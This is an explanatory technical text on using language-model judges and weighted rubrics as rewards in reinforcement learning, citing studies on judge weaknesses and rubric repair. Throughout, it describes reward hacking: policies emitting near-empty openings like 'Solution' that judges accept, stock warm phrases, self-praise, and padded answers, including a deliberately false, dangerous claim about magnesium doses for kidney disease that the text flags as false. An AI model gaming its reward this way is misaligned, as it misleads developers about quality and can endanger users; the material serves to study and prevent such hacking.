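An entailment classifier can only estimate whether one text supports another. A language model judge can follow instructions, so a developer can give it the principle as written, tell it how to treat borderline cases and ask for reasons. It can also use knowledge from its training, so a judge trained on medical literature may detect that the Harwick trial doesn't exist. However, its verdict can also depend on features unrelated to the principle, such as a polite closing line, and a policy can learn to produce them during training.

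### Training a preference model on a judge's choices

Bai and colleagues used a judge in Constitutional AI, but they did not give its verdicts directly to the policy. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which often complied with harmful requests. For example, it might name an app when a user asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi. They then prompted the model to point out what was harmful in its answer, and then to rewrite the answer. They ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of about 183,000 requests, drawing a principle at random from a list of 16 in each round. Finally, they fine-tuned a new model on the revised answers and ordinary helpful ones.

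This stage needs no scorer. It gives reinforcement learning a better starting point, because a policy can only learn from answers it sometimes writes. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. Large models did about as well when they revised without a critique.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful request. The judge received the conversation, the two answers labelled A and B, and one of 16 principles, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. Instead of asking for a written verdict, Bai and colleagues took the probabilities that the judge gave to "A" and "B" as its reply and rescaled them to add up to 1, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 became a label of 0.75 in favour of A. They trained a preference model on these labels and about 135,000 human comparisons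 of helpfulness, and used its score as the reward.

These graded labels worked much better than labels of 0 or 1, probably because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated. But when the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its reasoning usually named the better answer, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on them gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore limited these labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption with s at 1, a label of p trains the preference model toward a score difference of log(p/(1 − p)). That difference is 4.6 points for a label of 0.99 but only 0.4 for a label of 0.6, so the limit stops one confident verdict from creating a large difference in reward. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that judges now usually explain their reasoning before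 they choose, so the problem of overconfident labels is still relevant.

Crowdworkers found the finished policy less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm, and it almost never gave evasive answers. The comparison was somewhat biased in its favour, because the crowdworkers had instructions to mark down evasive answers, while the older human labels had probably rewarded them.

When training went on too long, the policy became overly harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. Such phrases suit almost any sensitive conversation and probably make an answer look kinder to a judge applying principles that favor politeness and friendliness. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. From reading samples, they thought the answers improved, but they did not measure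 the change.

### From one rating to a weighted checklist

Direct judging uses the judge's verdict on each new output as the reward, without a preference model. This requires a call to the judge for every output, but it means the verdicts are always about the current policy's outputs. In Constitutional AI, the judge compared only answers that the model wrote before reinforcement learning began.

A single rating from 1 to 10 doesn't tell the developer what an output got right or wrong, whereas a rubric splits the verdict into separate checks. Gunjal and colleagues calculate the reward for an output y to a prompt x as:

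r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that the output meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria for faults to avoid have a weight of 0.9 and use positive wording, such as "The response avoids misinformation". This gives the same reward as using negative weights. Checking a mathematical answer against the known solution is the special case with a single criterion.

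A rubric for the migraine question might have four criteria:

- says that it is unsure whether magnesium prevents migraine (1.0)
- reports what at least one real trial found (0.7)
- mentions diarrhoea as a side effect (0.3)
- cites no trial that does not exist (0.9)

The weights add up to 2.9. The table shows the rewards from a judge that makes no mistakes and from a credulous one, which counts any disclaimer as an admission of uncertainty and treats the Harwick trial as real. The advantages are what GRPO would calculate if the four answers formed a group.

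| Answer | Reward, perfect judge | Advantage | Reward, credulous judge | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.90 | +1.63 | 0.90 | +0.94 |
| Echo | 0.31 | +0.02 | 0.31 | −1.43 |
| Fabrication | 0 | −0.82 | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| Hedged fabrication | 0 | −0.82 | 0.90 | +0.94 |

The credulous judge gets 11 of its 16 verdicts right, but it gives the hedged fabrication the same reward as the honest answer, so the policy would learn to write both. The perfect judge separates the two clearly, though it very slightly reinforces the echo because that response doesn't cite a nonexistent trial.

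Gunjal and colleagues tested how much a rubric helps by training Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 medical prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers against physicians' criteria. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave each answer a single rating from 1 to 10 in every case below, but received different texts to guide it. The scores are for 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

| What the judge received besides the question and answer | Score |
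|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A physician's rubric | 34.8% |

About two thirds of the improvement came from giving the judge at least some information about what a good answer contains. Turning a reference answer into a rubric added another four points. The benchmark may exaggerate this gain, because it also uses rubrics and so favours a policy trained to cover a checklist. But rubrics also helped on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, raising accuracy by up to 7% in relative terms over plain ratings.

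Gunjal and colleagues also found that a fixed list of criteria for every prompt, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, because it missed what each question needed. Removing the rubric criteria that described faults to avoid left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suspect that the model writing the rubrics could not predict which faults the policy would commit. A developer whose principle forbids invented sources may therefore have to look at the sources the policy invents before writing the criterion.

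Having the judge give a single rating with the whole rubric in view produced better policies than adding up separate verdicts on each criterion. However, separate verdicts let a developer see which criterion earned an output its reward. Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a project that checked final answers on closed problems and used rubrics for open-ended questions. This combination did better than either reward alone.

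### Written principles at Anthropic and OpenAI

According to Lambert, Anthropic uses Constitutional AI for its Claude models. OpenAI's counterpart to Claude's Constitution is the Model Spec, its "formal framework for model behavior" (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026).

*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains how OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI removed much of the detailed guidance on style, saying that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to train models to understand why the principles matter.

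This change makes scoring harder. A judge can check "mentions diarrhoea as a side effect" by looking for one statement, but what counts as "care" depends on the conversation. To use such a value as a reward, a developer has to either trust the judge to interpret it or write more specific criteria for each prompt, which brings back some of the detail the document left out. Lambert describes a common compromise where developers write a general rubric for each subject area and a supervising model adapts it to each prompt.

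### Near-empty answers that judges accept

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) begins with a training run that collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, only had to check whether the policy's answer to each question matched a supplied reference answer. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Many were just openings, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them.

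Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such strings on a range of judges, using questions from five collections covering mathematics and general reasoning. Four of the strings were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were three English openings and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of them answers any question, so every acceptance is a false positive.

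| Judge | Average acceptance rate | Highest rate for one string on one collection |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with truncated answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But a policy can easily find this weakness, because "Solution" is a normal way to start an answer and the policy only has to stop there.

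Among the Qwen2.5 judges, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low acceptance rates for the empty strings and judged ordinary answers accurately, while those with 32 and 72 billion accepted the empty strings more often. A large judge may solve the problem itself and accept the answer because its own solution matches the reference. Consistent with this, removing the question from the prompt reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning questions, where many answers can't be judged without the question.

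Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts was an unreliable defence. It lowered the average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The repair that worked was to train the judge on truncated answers. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which typically restated the task. They labelled these sentences wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples of correct and incorrect answers. None of the ten test strings was among them. The retrained judge accepted almost no empty answers and agreed with people on ordinary answers about as well as GPT-4o did.

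The last two rows of the table come from the same 7-billion-parameter model, so comparing them shows how much the truncated answers contributed. Ordinary training as a judge had already reduced the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, and the truncated answers mainly removed the worst remaining cases. However, Zhao and colleagues chose the ten strings in advance, and training a policy against the repaired judge could turn up others.

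Under the magnesium rubric, even a perfect judge would still give a lone colon 0.31, the same score as the echo. The developer would therefore also have to give credit for avoiding a fault only when the output answers the question.

### A policy that learns the judge's mistakes

Tests with fixed strings can reveal that a judge has a weakness, but not how much of a policy's reward will come from exploiting it. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. For each subject, they used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in one run and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge in another, with all other settings the same. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the outputs with the same rubrics, but its scores did not affect the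 reward.

Before training, the weak judge agreed with the majority of the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

Their main measure, the *exploitation rate*, considers only criteria that the policy has just begun to get credit for. Every 25 training steps, the policy answers 300 test prompts. For each criterion, N is 1 if the training judge credits it now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it now. Otherwise they are 0. With w as the criterion's weight, the rate is:

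Exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

The sums cover every criterion of every test prompt. Suppose an answer about magnesium newly gets credit for admitting uncertainty (1.0) and for reporting a real trial (0.7), and the whole panel rejects only the second credit. The rate for that answer is 0.7/1.7, or 41%.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts, so by the end of training most of the new credit was for criteria that the policy had not met. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge and larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

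The judge's starting rate of 39% is a share of its acceptances, whereas the 10% of medical criteria it wrongly accepted before training is a share of all its verdicts. The first figure is higher because an untrained policy fails most criteria, which leaves few correct acceptances. Suppose an output meets 30 criteria out of 100. A judge that misses 7 of these and wrongly accepts 10 of the others accepts 33 in total, and 30% of its acceptances are mistakes. A developer choosing a judge should therefore check what share of its acceptances are wrong, as well as its overall accuracy.

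The exploitation rate is a share, so it can also rise because genuine improvements run out, which was probably part of the cause here. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score for the outputs rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps and then stopped improving, while the training judge's score kept rising.

The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies the criteria that pass and those that fail. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 and the strong training judge scored 80, so some of the mistakes attributed to the training judge may be the panel's. Some real mistakes also go uncounted, because all three panel members must reject a criterion for a mistake to be counted.

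The weak judge scored 76 on medicine and 75 on science, about five points below the strong one. This modest difference in measured accuracy accompanied a very large difference in training results. The experts had graded answers from older GPT-4 models, not from the policies in these runs, so the gap on the policies' outputs could be wider. Each combination of subject and judge had only one training run.

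### What the judges got wrong

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. They had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each mistake and grouped the descriptions into three types. The examples in the table apply these types to the principle "Say when you are unsure, and do not invent sources".

| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
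|---|---|---|
| The output meets only part of a criterion that has several parts | 36.0% | The judge accepts the hedged fabrication because it contains a disclaimer, and overlooks the invented trial |
| The judge infers something that the output doesn't state | 34.6% | "Small trials found fewer attacks, so take magnesium daily" passes because the word "small" suggests doubt |
| The output is on the right topic but doesn't make the required statement | 29.4% | The echo passes because it is about admitting uncertainty, although it admits none |

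The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as evidence that the mistakes come from the difficulty of checking rubrics rather than from one model's weaknesses. If they are right, replacing the judge would reduce the number of mistakes without eliminating any type. However, a language model also sorted the mistakes by type, which could have made the two judges look more alike than they were.

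Better instructions may not help much with the first type. The judge's prompt already required it to accept a criterion only if the output met every part, yet missing one of two required parts was still the most common mistake, at 32.9%. Splitting the criterion into its parts is more promising. Lambert reproduces a prompt for writing rubrics that requires each criterion to cover only one thing.

A side effect of splitting is that a weighted sum rewards each part separately. If "says when it is unsure" and "invents no source" have equal weight, a judge that detects the invented trial but accepts the disclaimer still gives the response half the reward. A developer who wants both could multiply the two verdicts, so that failing either one makes the reward zero.

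### Adding a known bias to a judge

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited or when it started. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a way around this, a training set-up called CHERRL in which researchers add one known bias to the reward:

J_biased = J_clean + α·b

An ordinary judge gives the rubric score, J_clean, which is between 0 and 1. A second judge checks for one chosen feature and sets b to 1 if the output has it and to 0 if not. With α at 0.5, adding the feature increases the reward as much as raising the rubric score by 0.5. The researchers record both parts of the reward, so they can see when the policy starts to collect the bonus.

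They trained Qwen3-4B on two kinds of task, medical questions from HealthBench and instructions with detailed requirements. Each of eight runs added a bonus to the reward for one feature. They defined the start of hacking as the step at which the bonus had noticeably inflated the reward and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring outputs. The last column gives the trained model's score on a benchmark for the kind of task it was trained on. Without any bonus, training raised this score from 42.8 to 47.4 for medical questions and from 31.7 to 33.3 for instructions.

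| Rewarded feature | Task | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm or polite closing | Medical | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Set phrase, such as "feel free" | Medical | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Certain words, such as "empower" | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Three-part structure | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Praise for its own answer | Medical | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
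| Praise for its own answer | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Warm or polite closing | Instructions | – | Never | – |
| Three-part structure | Medical | – | Never | – |

The researchers explain the differences in timing by how often the feature occurred in good answers early in training. If P(B | T) is the share of successful outputs with the feature and P(B | ¬T) is the share of unsuccessful ones, the *odds ratio* is:

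OR = [P(B | T) / (1 − P(B | T))] / [P(B | ¬T) / (1 − P(B | ¬T))]

They calculated the ratio over the first 60 steps, before any hacking began, and counted an output as good if its clean score was above 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in good and bad outputs. At a ratio of 0.53, if 20% of bad outputs contained self-praise, about 12% of good ones would.

When the ratio is near or above 1, ordinary training on the rubric does little to discourage the feature, and the bonus can make it more common from the start. When the ratio is low, outputs with the feature tend to have lower clean scores, which offsets part of the bonus, so the policy takes longer to learn that the feature raises its reward.

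The pattern is plausible but rests on six runs, and the ordering isn't exact, since the feature with the highest ratio was the third to cause hacking. The ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is overall, and the researchers suggest that two runs showed no hacking because their features were rare. They expect that much longer training might have led to hacking in those runs too.

A larger bonus made hacking start sooner. For the set phrase in medical answers, hacking began at step 133 when α was 0.3, at step 91 when it was 0.5, and at step 70 when it was 1.0. A weaker bias in a real judge may therefore only delay hacking.

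Once hacking had started, the feature usually became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part structure, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs, whatever the size of the bonus. The structure seems to have been hard for the policy to produce. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the structure only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for each of the other three.

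The biases that the policy took longest to exploit did the most damage. Self-praise left both models scoring lower on their respective benchmarks than before training, by 6.7 points on medical questions and 8.0 on instructions. A 300-step trial run would not have revealed either drop.

A general benchmark could also have missed the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to varied requests, the instruction model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without any bonus. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge rewards some of the same habits the policy had learned to exploit.

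## When the principles are applied correctly but leave things out

A perfect judge would make none of the judging mistakes described so far, but it would still check only what somebody had written down. A developer can list the facts that a good answer about magnesium should contain, but can't list every way the answer could be false, irrelevant or dangerous. A policy can therefore raise its reward by adding the listed facts, even if the answer gets worse in ways the list doesn't cover.

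### A dangerous answer with a perfect score

Suppose a developer extends the migraine rubric to eight criteria. Seven are *presence criteria*, which give a response credit for containing something, and together they carry 80% of the weight. The eighth is an *absence criterion*, which gives credit for avoiding something.

A padded answer could read: "I am not sure whether magnesium prevents migraine. Some small trials found fewer attacks, using about 600 mg a day. It can cause diarrhoea. Spinach and pumpkin seeds are rich in magnesium, and propranolol also prevents migraine. People with kidney disease can safely take twice that dose. See your doctor before you start." The claim about kidney disease is false. Impaired kidneys clear magnesium poorly, so high doses can build up to dangerous levels.

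| Criterion | Weight | Type | Honest answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is unsure whether magnesium prevents migraine | 1.0 | Presence | Yes | Yes |
| Reports what at least one real trial found | 0.7 | Presence | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a daily dose that a trial used | 0.7 | Presence | No | Yes |
| Mentions diarrhoea as a side effect | 0.3 | Presence | No | Yes |
| Names two foods rich in magnesium | 0.3 | Presence | No | Yes |
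| Names another treatment that prevents migraine | 0.3 | Presence | No | Yes |
| Advises the patient to see a doctor | 0.3 | Presence | No | Yes |
| Cites no trial that does not exist | 0.9 | Absence | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | | **0.58** | **1.00** |

The sentence about kidney disease is false and dangerous, because damaged kidneys clear magnesium poorly, so it can build up to toxic levels. No criterion mentions kidneys, so a judge that applies the criteria correctly must give the padded answer full marks.

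### Judging with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this effect in their medical run with the strong training judge. They compared the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The three judges on their reference panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The next table shows the judges' average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

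| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The three judges agreed on the direction of the main changes. A stronger training judge reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In science, overall quality fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

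This reference evaluation has its own weaknesses. All the judges were language models, and their instructions for judging without a rubric were not neutral, since a response that listed many items and got several wrong was supposed to score below a shorter, fully accurate one. The scale for factual correctness counts errors, so an answer three times as long gets a lower rating even if the same share of its claims is wrong. Some of the measured decline is therefore a penalty for length, though a patient who reads more false claims is still worse off.

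The effect was smaller on prompts from HealthBench. The judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of prompts, excluding ties, and overall quality fell by 0.24 points. But the policy's official HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31 during the same training. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so a developer who used it as the only outside check would have seen steady improvement.

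### Missing penalties, or criteria that offset each other

A language model sorted the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts by what each one required. Presence criteria, which require an answer to include something, had 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which require it to leave something out, had 8.6%, and the rest was unclassified. Criteria requiring a specific statement had almost half of the weight. During training, the share of presence weight that the policy earned rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence weight fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers such as advice to see a doctor, which a policy can add to any answer in one stock sentence.

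Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training and found that those meeting more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of incorrect claims was not higher (−0.01), so errors seem to have accumulated because the policy made more claims, not because each claim became less reliable. These findings are correlational, and they did not train a policy on rubrics with a different balance, so they can't show that the balance caused the decline.

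*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes this instead to weighted sums, which let a policy make up for one serious failure with several easy successes. In its medical experiments too, rubric scores rose while answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's, judged by physicians' criteria that were not used in training. The decline shrank by a third when the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, were grouped so that an answer earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. Making answers shorter barely reduced the decline.

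The magnesium rubric shows why grouping can matter. Suppose the developer notices the kidney claim and adds "gives no dangerous advice about doses", with a weight of 0.9. The padded answer now scores 4.5/5.4, or 0.83, and the honest answer 3.5/5.4, or 0.65, so training would still favour the padded answer, despite its dangerous advice. The new criterion would need a weight above 1.9 to reverse the order. If the developer instead gives credit for the two absence criteria and the two most important presence criteria (admitting uncertainty and reporting a real trial) only when an answer meets all four, the padded answer drops to 0.35 and the honest one stays at 0.65. But grouping helps only once somebody has thought of the missing criterion, and it left two thirds of the loss in the medical experiments unexplained.

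### What language models leave out when they write rubrics

Language models write most training rubrics, because experts are expensive. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites a test on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, in which replacing generated rubrics with human ones improved judging accuracy by 27% on average. The generated rubrics focused on surface features such as format and length, and left out unstated requirements such as checking whether the task was possible. In an example from *RubricBench* (2026), a user asked for code to "handle all cases", which was impossible. The generated rubric penalized a correct refusal for containing no code and rewarded an invented solution.

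Such failures matter a great deal for a principle about admitting uncertainty. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 169 tasks that require a conclusion the supplied documents don't support. One task requires a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no prevention trials and only very weak evidence for hospital patients. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave 15 points for stating one percentage, 15 for not hedging, and 20 for answering 0.0% on prevention, on the reasoning that no trials exist. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100. An honest answer explaining that the documents don't support such an estimate scored 36.

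To find these defects systematically, they had one model write a rubric from the question and documents, and a second model, the attacker, write an answer designed to score well on it. A judge used the rubric to score the attacker's answer and a prepared honest one. A checking model then compared the attacker's answer with a list of what an honest answer must and must not claim. The model that wrote the rubric had not seen this list. A rubric counted as exploited if the attacker's answer violated the list and scored at least as high as the honest one.

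Across eleven rubric-writing models, attackers exploited 8% to 26% of rubrics on the main set of 150 tasks and 36% to 98% on 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty. Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate for three models on the difficult tasks, from 36% to 22%, 42% to 36% and 67% to 49%. Rubrics that Qin and colleagues derived from the lists of honest claims were never exploited, but this is partly because the checking model used the same lists.

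The exact rates are unreliable. Changing only the checking model gave rates of 33%, 76% and 67% on the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores. The attacker also read the rubric, which a policy in training doesn't. In a small test without an attacker, a model that had not seen the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 tasks. It wrote no honest answers on five tasks, but on the other 13 the generated rubric always gave the top score to an honest answer. Mild selection was therefore safe in that test, but training applies much stronger selection, and a policy can discover a rubric's contents through thousands of scored attempts.

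### Attacking and repairing a rubric before training

A developer can use the same kind of attack to improve a rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes two defects in rubrics. A rubric may omit a criterion, so an answer that names Paris as the capital of France gets full marks even if it places the city in Asia. Or a criterion may be too loose, such as one that gives credit for defining convergence but doesn't specify what a correct definition is.

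Their method alternates attack and repair:

1. An attacker writes an answer meant to pass every criterion while failing the task, and describes the flaw.
2. The judge checks that the answer really does get full marks.
3. Another model, which sees neither the rubric nor the scores, decides whether the flaw is real and serious.
4. If it is, a repair model edits the rubric. The edit stands only if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer approves the change.

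The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted edit. On nine sets of answer pairs with a known better answer, the repaired rubrics picked the better one 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the originals. Most of this gain depended on having the attacker write a flawed answer, because accuracy was only 71.7% when it just described possible flaws. The average number of criteria hardly changed (from 4.4 to 4.7 on one group of tests), so the improvement came mostly from better criteria rather than longer lists.

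Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on 2,000 user requests, using either the original or the repaired rubrics. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, Qwen2.5-7B's length-adjusted win rate was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training with the original rubrics and 33.6% after training with the repaired ones. The stronger Qwen3-4B started at 40.0% and reached 41.7% with the original rubrics and 42.4% with the repaired ones. The evidence that repair reduces reward hacking is indirect, because language models judged all of these comparisons and the researchers did not track reward against quality during training.

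The test for accepting an edit is also weak. Adding the criterion about dangerous doses to the magnesium rubric would pass the test because the padded answer would no longer get full marks, but that answer would still score higher than the honest one, 0.83 to 0.65. A stricter test would require the flawed answer to score below a sound one.

In a related method from *Rubricon* (2026), a reviewer lists the flaws in a deliberately weak answer without having seen the rubric, and a model then turns the valid flaws into criteria. Its instructions include a warning that some flaws may be specific to that answer. Without a filter for these, a rubric could fill up with prohibitions that no other output would break.

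### Revising the rubric as the policy changes

Anyone who writes criteria before training can only predict what the policy will do. *Rubric Dropout* mentions one approach, adding a fixed set of negative criteria for known failures. But in Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics, the criteria about faults made no difference to the results.

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) instead add criteria to the rubric during training. They illustrate the need with a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric gives credit for saying that limewater turns milky. It gives the same score to an answer that adds the useful point that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and to one that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility.

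They also derive a limit on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect training. Suppose true quality is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, and the rubric contains only some of them. Let g_U be the update that true quality would produce and g_R the update that the rubric produces. Then:

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √E[‖∇ log π‖²] · ‖w_missing‖₁

The last factor is the total weight of the missing criteria, and the square root measures how sensitive the policy's output probabilities are to changes in its parameters. Adding an important missing criterion lowers the limit. But a developer can't calculate the limit without knowing the weight of criteria nobody has written yet.

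At each training step, their method pairs answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version, eight pairs for each prompt. A language model looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into about eight weighted criteria, which are added to the original rubric. One of these criteria gave credit for avoiding "over-specification and over-enumeration", which discourages padding. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that Qwen2.5-7B won on two general benchmarks.

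| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Judge's rating without a rubric | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Rubric written by a model | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Rubric written by people | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human rubric plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Human rubric plus criteria added during training | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

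The human rubrics raised the plain AlpacaEval score by 16 points, but the gain disappears when scores are adjusted for length. This fits the finding that rubrics made mostly of presence criteria reward longer answers. Adding criteria during training improved on the human rubric alone by 2.4 points, much less than the plain scores suggest.

The method depends on the preferences of the model that compares the answers. If that model favors a new pattern in the policy's answers, such as warm closing lines, it could write a criterion that rewards the pattern.

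### Telling very good answers apart

A rubric can also fail by giving the same score to a good answer and an excellent one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show that errors among the highest-scoring outputs do the most harm. The reason is the factor exp(r/β) that comes with the KL penalty, which makes high-scoring outputs dominate. Assume that the starting model's outputs have true qualities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the scorer's rewards have the same spread. If u is the reward and q(u) the true quality of an output with that reward, the trained policy's average quality is:

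∫₀¹ q(u) · exp(u/β) du / [β(exp(1/β) − 1)]

With β at 0.1, a scorer that ranks all outputs correctly raises average quality from 0.50 to 0.90. Average quality still reaches 0.90 if the scorer reverses the order of the worse half of outputs, but only 0.60 if it reverses the better half.

One remedy is to collect answers from strong models, score them with the current rubric, and have a language model identify what distinguishes the top two. The language model then uses that difference to add or revise criteria, and the process repeats. In a medical experiment, the policy trained on the initial rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons with a stronger model. The win rate rose to 22.4% when the rubrics were refined with one pair of weaker answers, 26.5% with one pair of excellent answers, and 34.4% with four varied pairs of excellent answers. In longer runs, quality still declined eventually, but much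 later than with the initial rubrics.

Comparing excellent answers is a poor way to find prohibitions, however, because excellent answers seldom contain serious faults. In the medical experiments, only 6.6% of the refinements introduced penalties or prohibitions, and these came more often from the weaker pairs. One refinement from excellent answers required a mention of urgent imaging, which is another presence criterion. A developer worried about false or dangerous claims also needs to study bad answers, as in the attack-and-repair method.

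### General principles or specific criteria

Specific criteria are easier to check, but a general one such as "contains nothing that could harm a patient who followed it" covers dangers its author never considered. It would rule out the kidney claim only if the judge knew that magnesium is dangerous for people with kidney disease. A more general criterion therefore reduces specification error but risks more scorer error.

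Rubric writers are commonly advised to make their criteria specific. *Chasing the Tail*, for example, uses a prompt that rejects "the response must be accurate" as too vague and requires criteria that a judge can check without looking anything up. These requirements should make verdicts more reliable, but they also exclude the criteria most likely to catch a falsehood that the rubric's writer didn't anticipate.

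The experiments give some support to each side. Rezaei and colleagues found that training on a judge's general rating, without a rubric, produced the lowest length-adjusted score, below even that of the untrained model. General judgment therefore doesn't prevent padding when the policy trains on it. Adding fixed general criteria to the human rubrics improved the length-adjusted and Arena-Hard scores, but lowered the policy's win rate from 62.2% to 59.1% on held-out prompts like those used in training.

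Qin and colleagues found that specific criteria can help an attacker by listing the false claims that earn points. They also tested a generic rubric that asked for decisive, well-cited answers and penalized hedging. Attackers exploited it on 64% of the difficult tasks, no more often than they exploited the task-specific rubrics from seven of the eleven models. But the generic rubric discouraged honesty by design, so the comparison doesn't show how well a sound general principle would do. The rubrics that attackers never exploited were also specific. They named the claims that the evidence ruled out, so someone had to work out the honest answer first.

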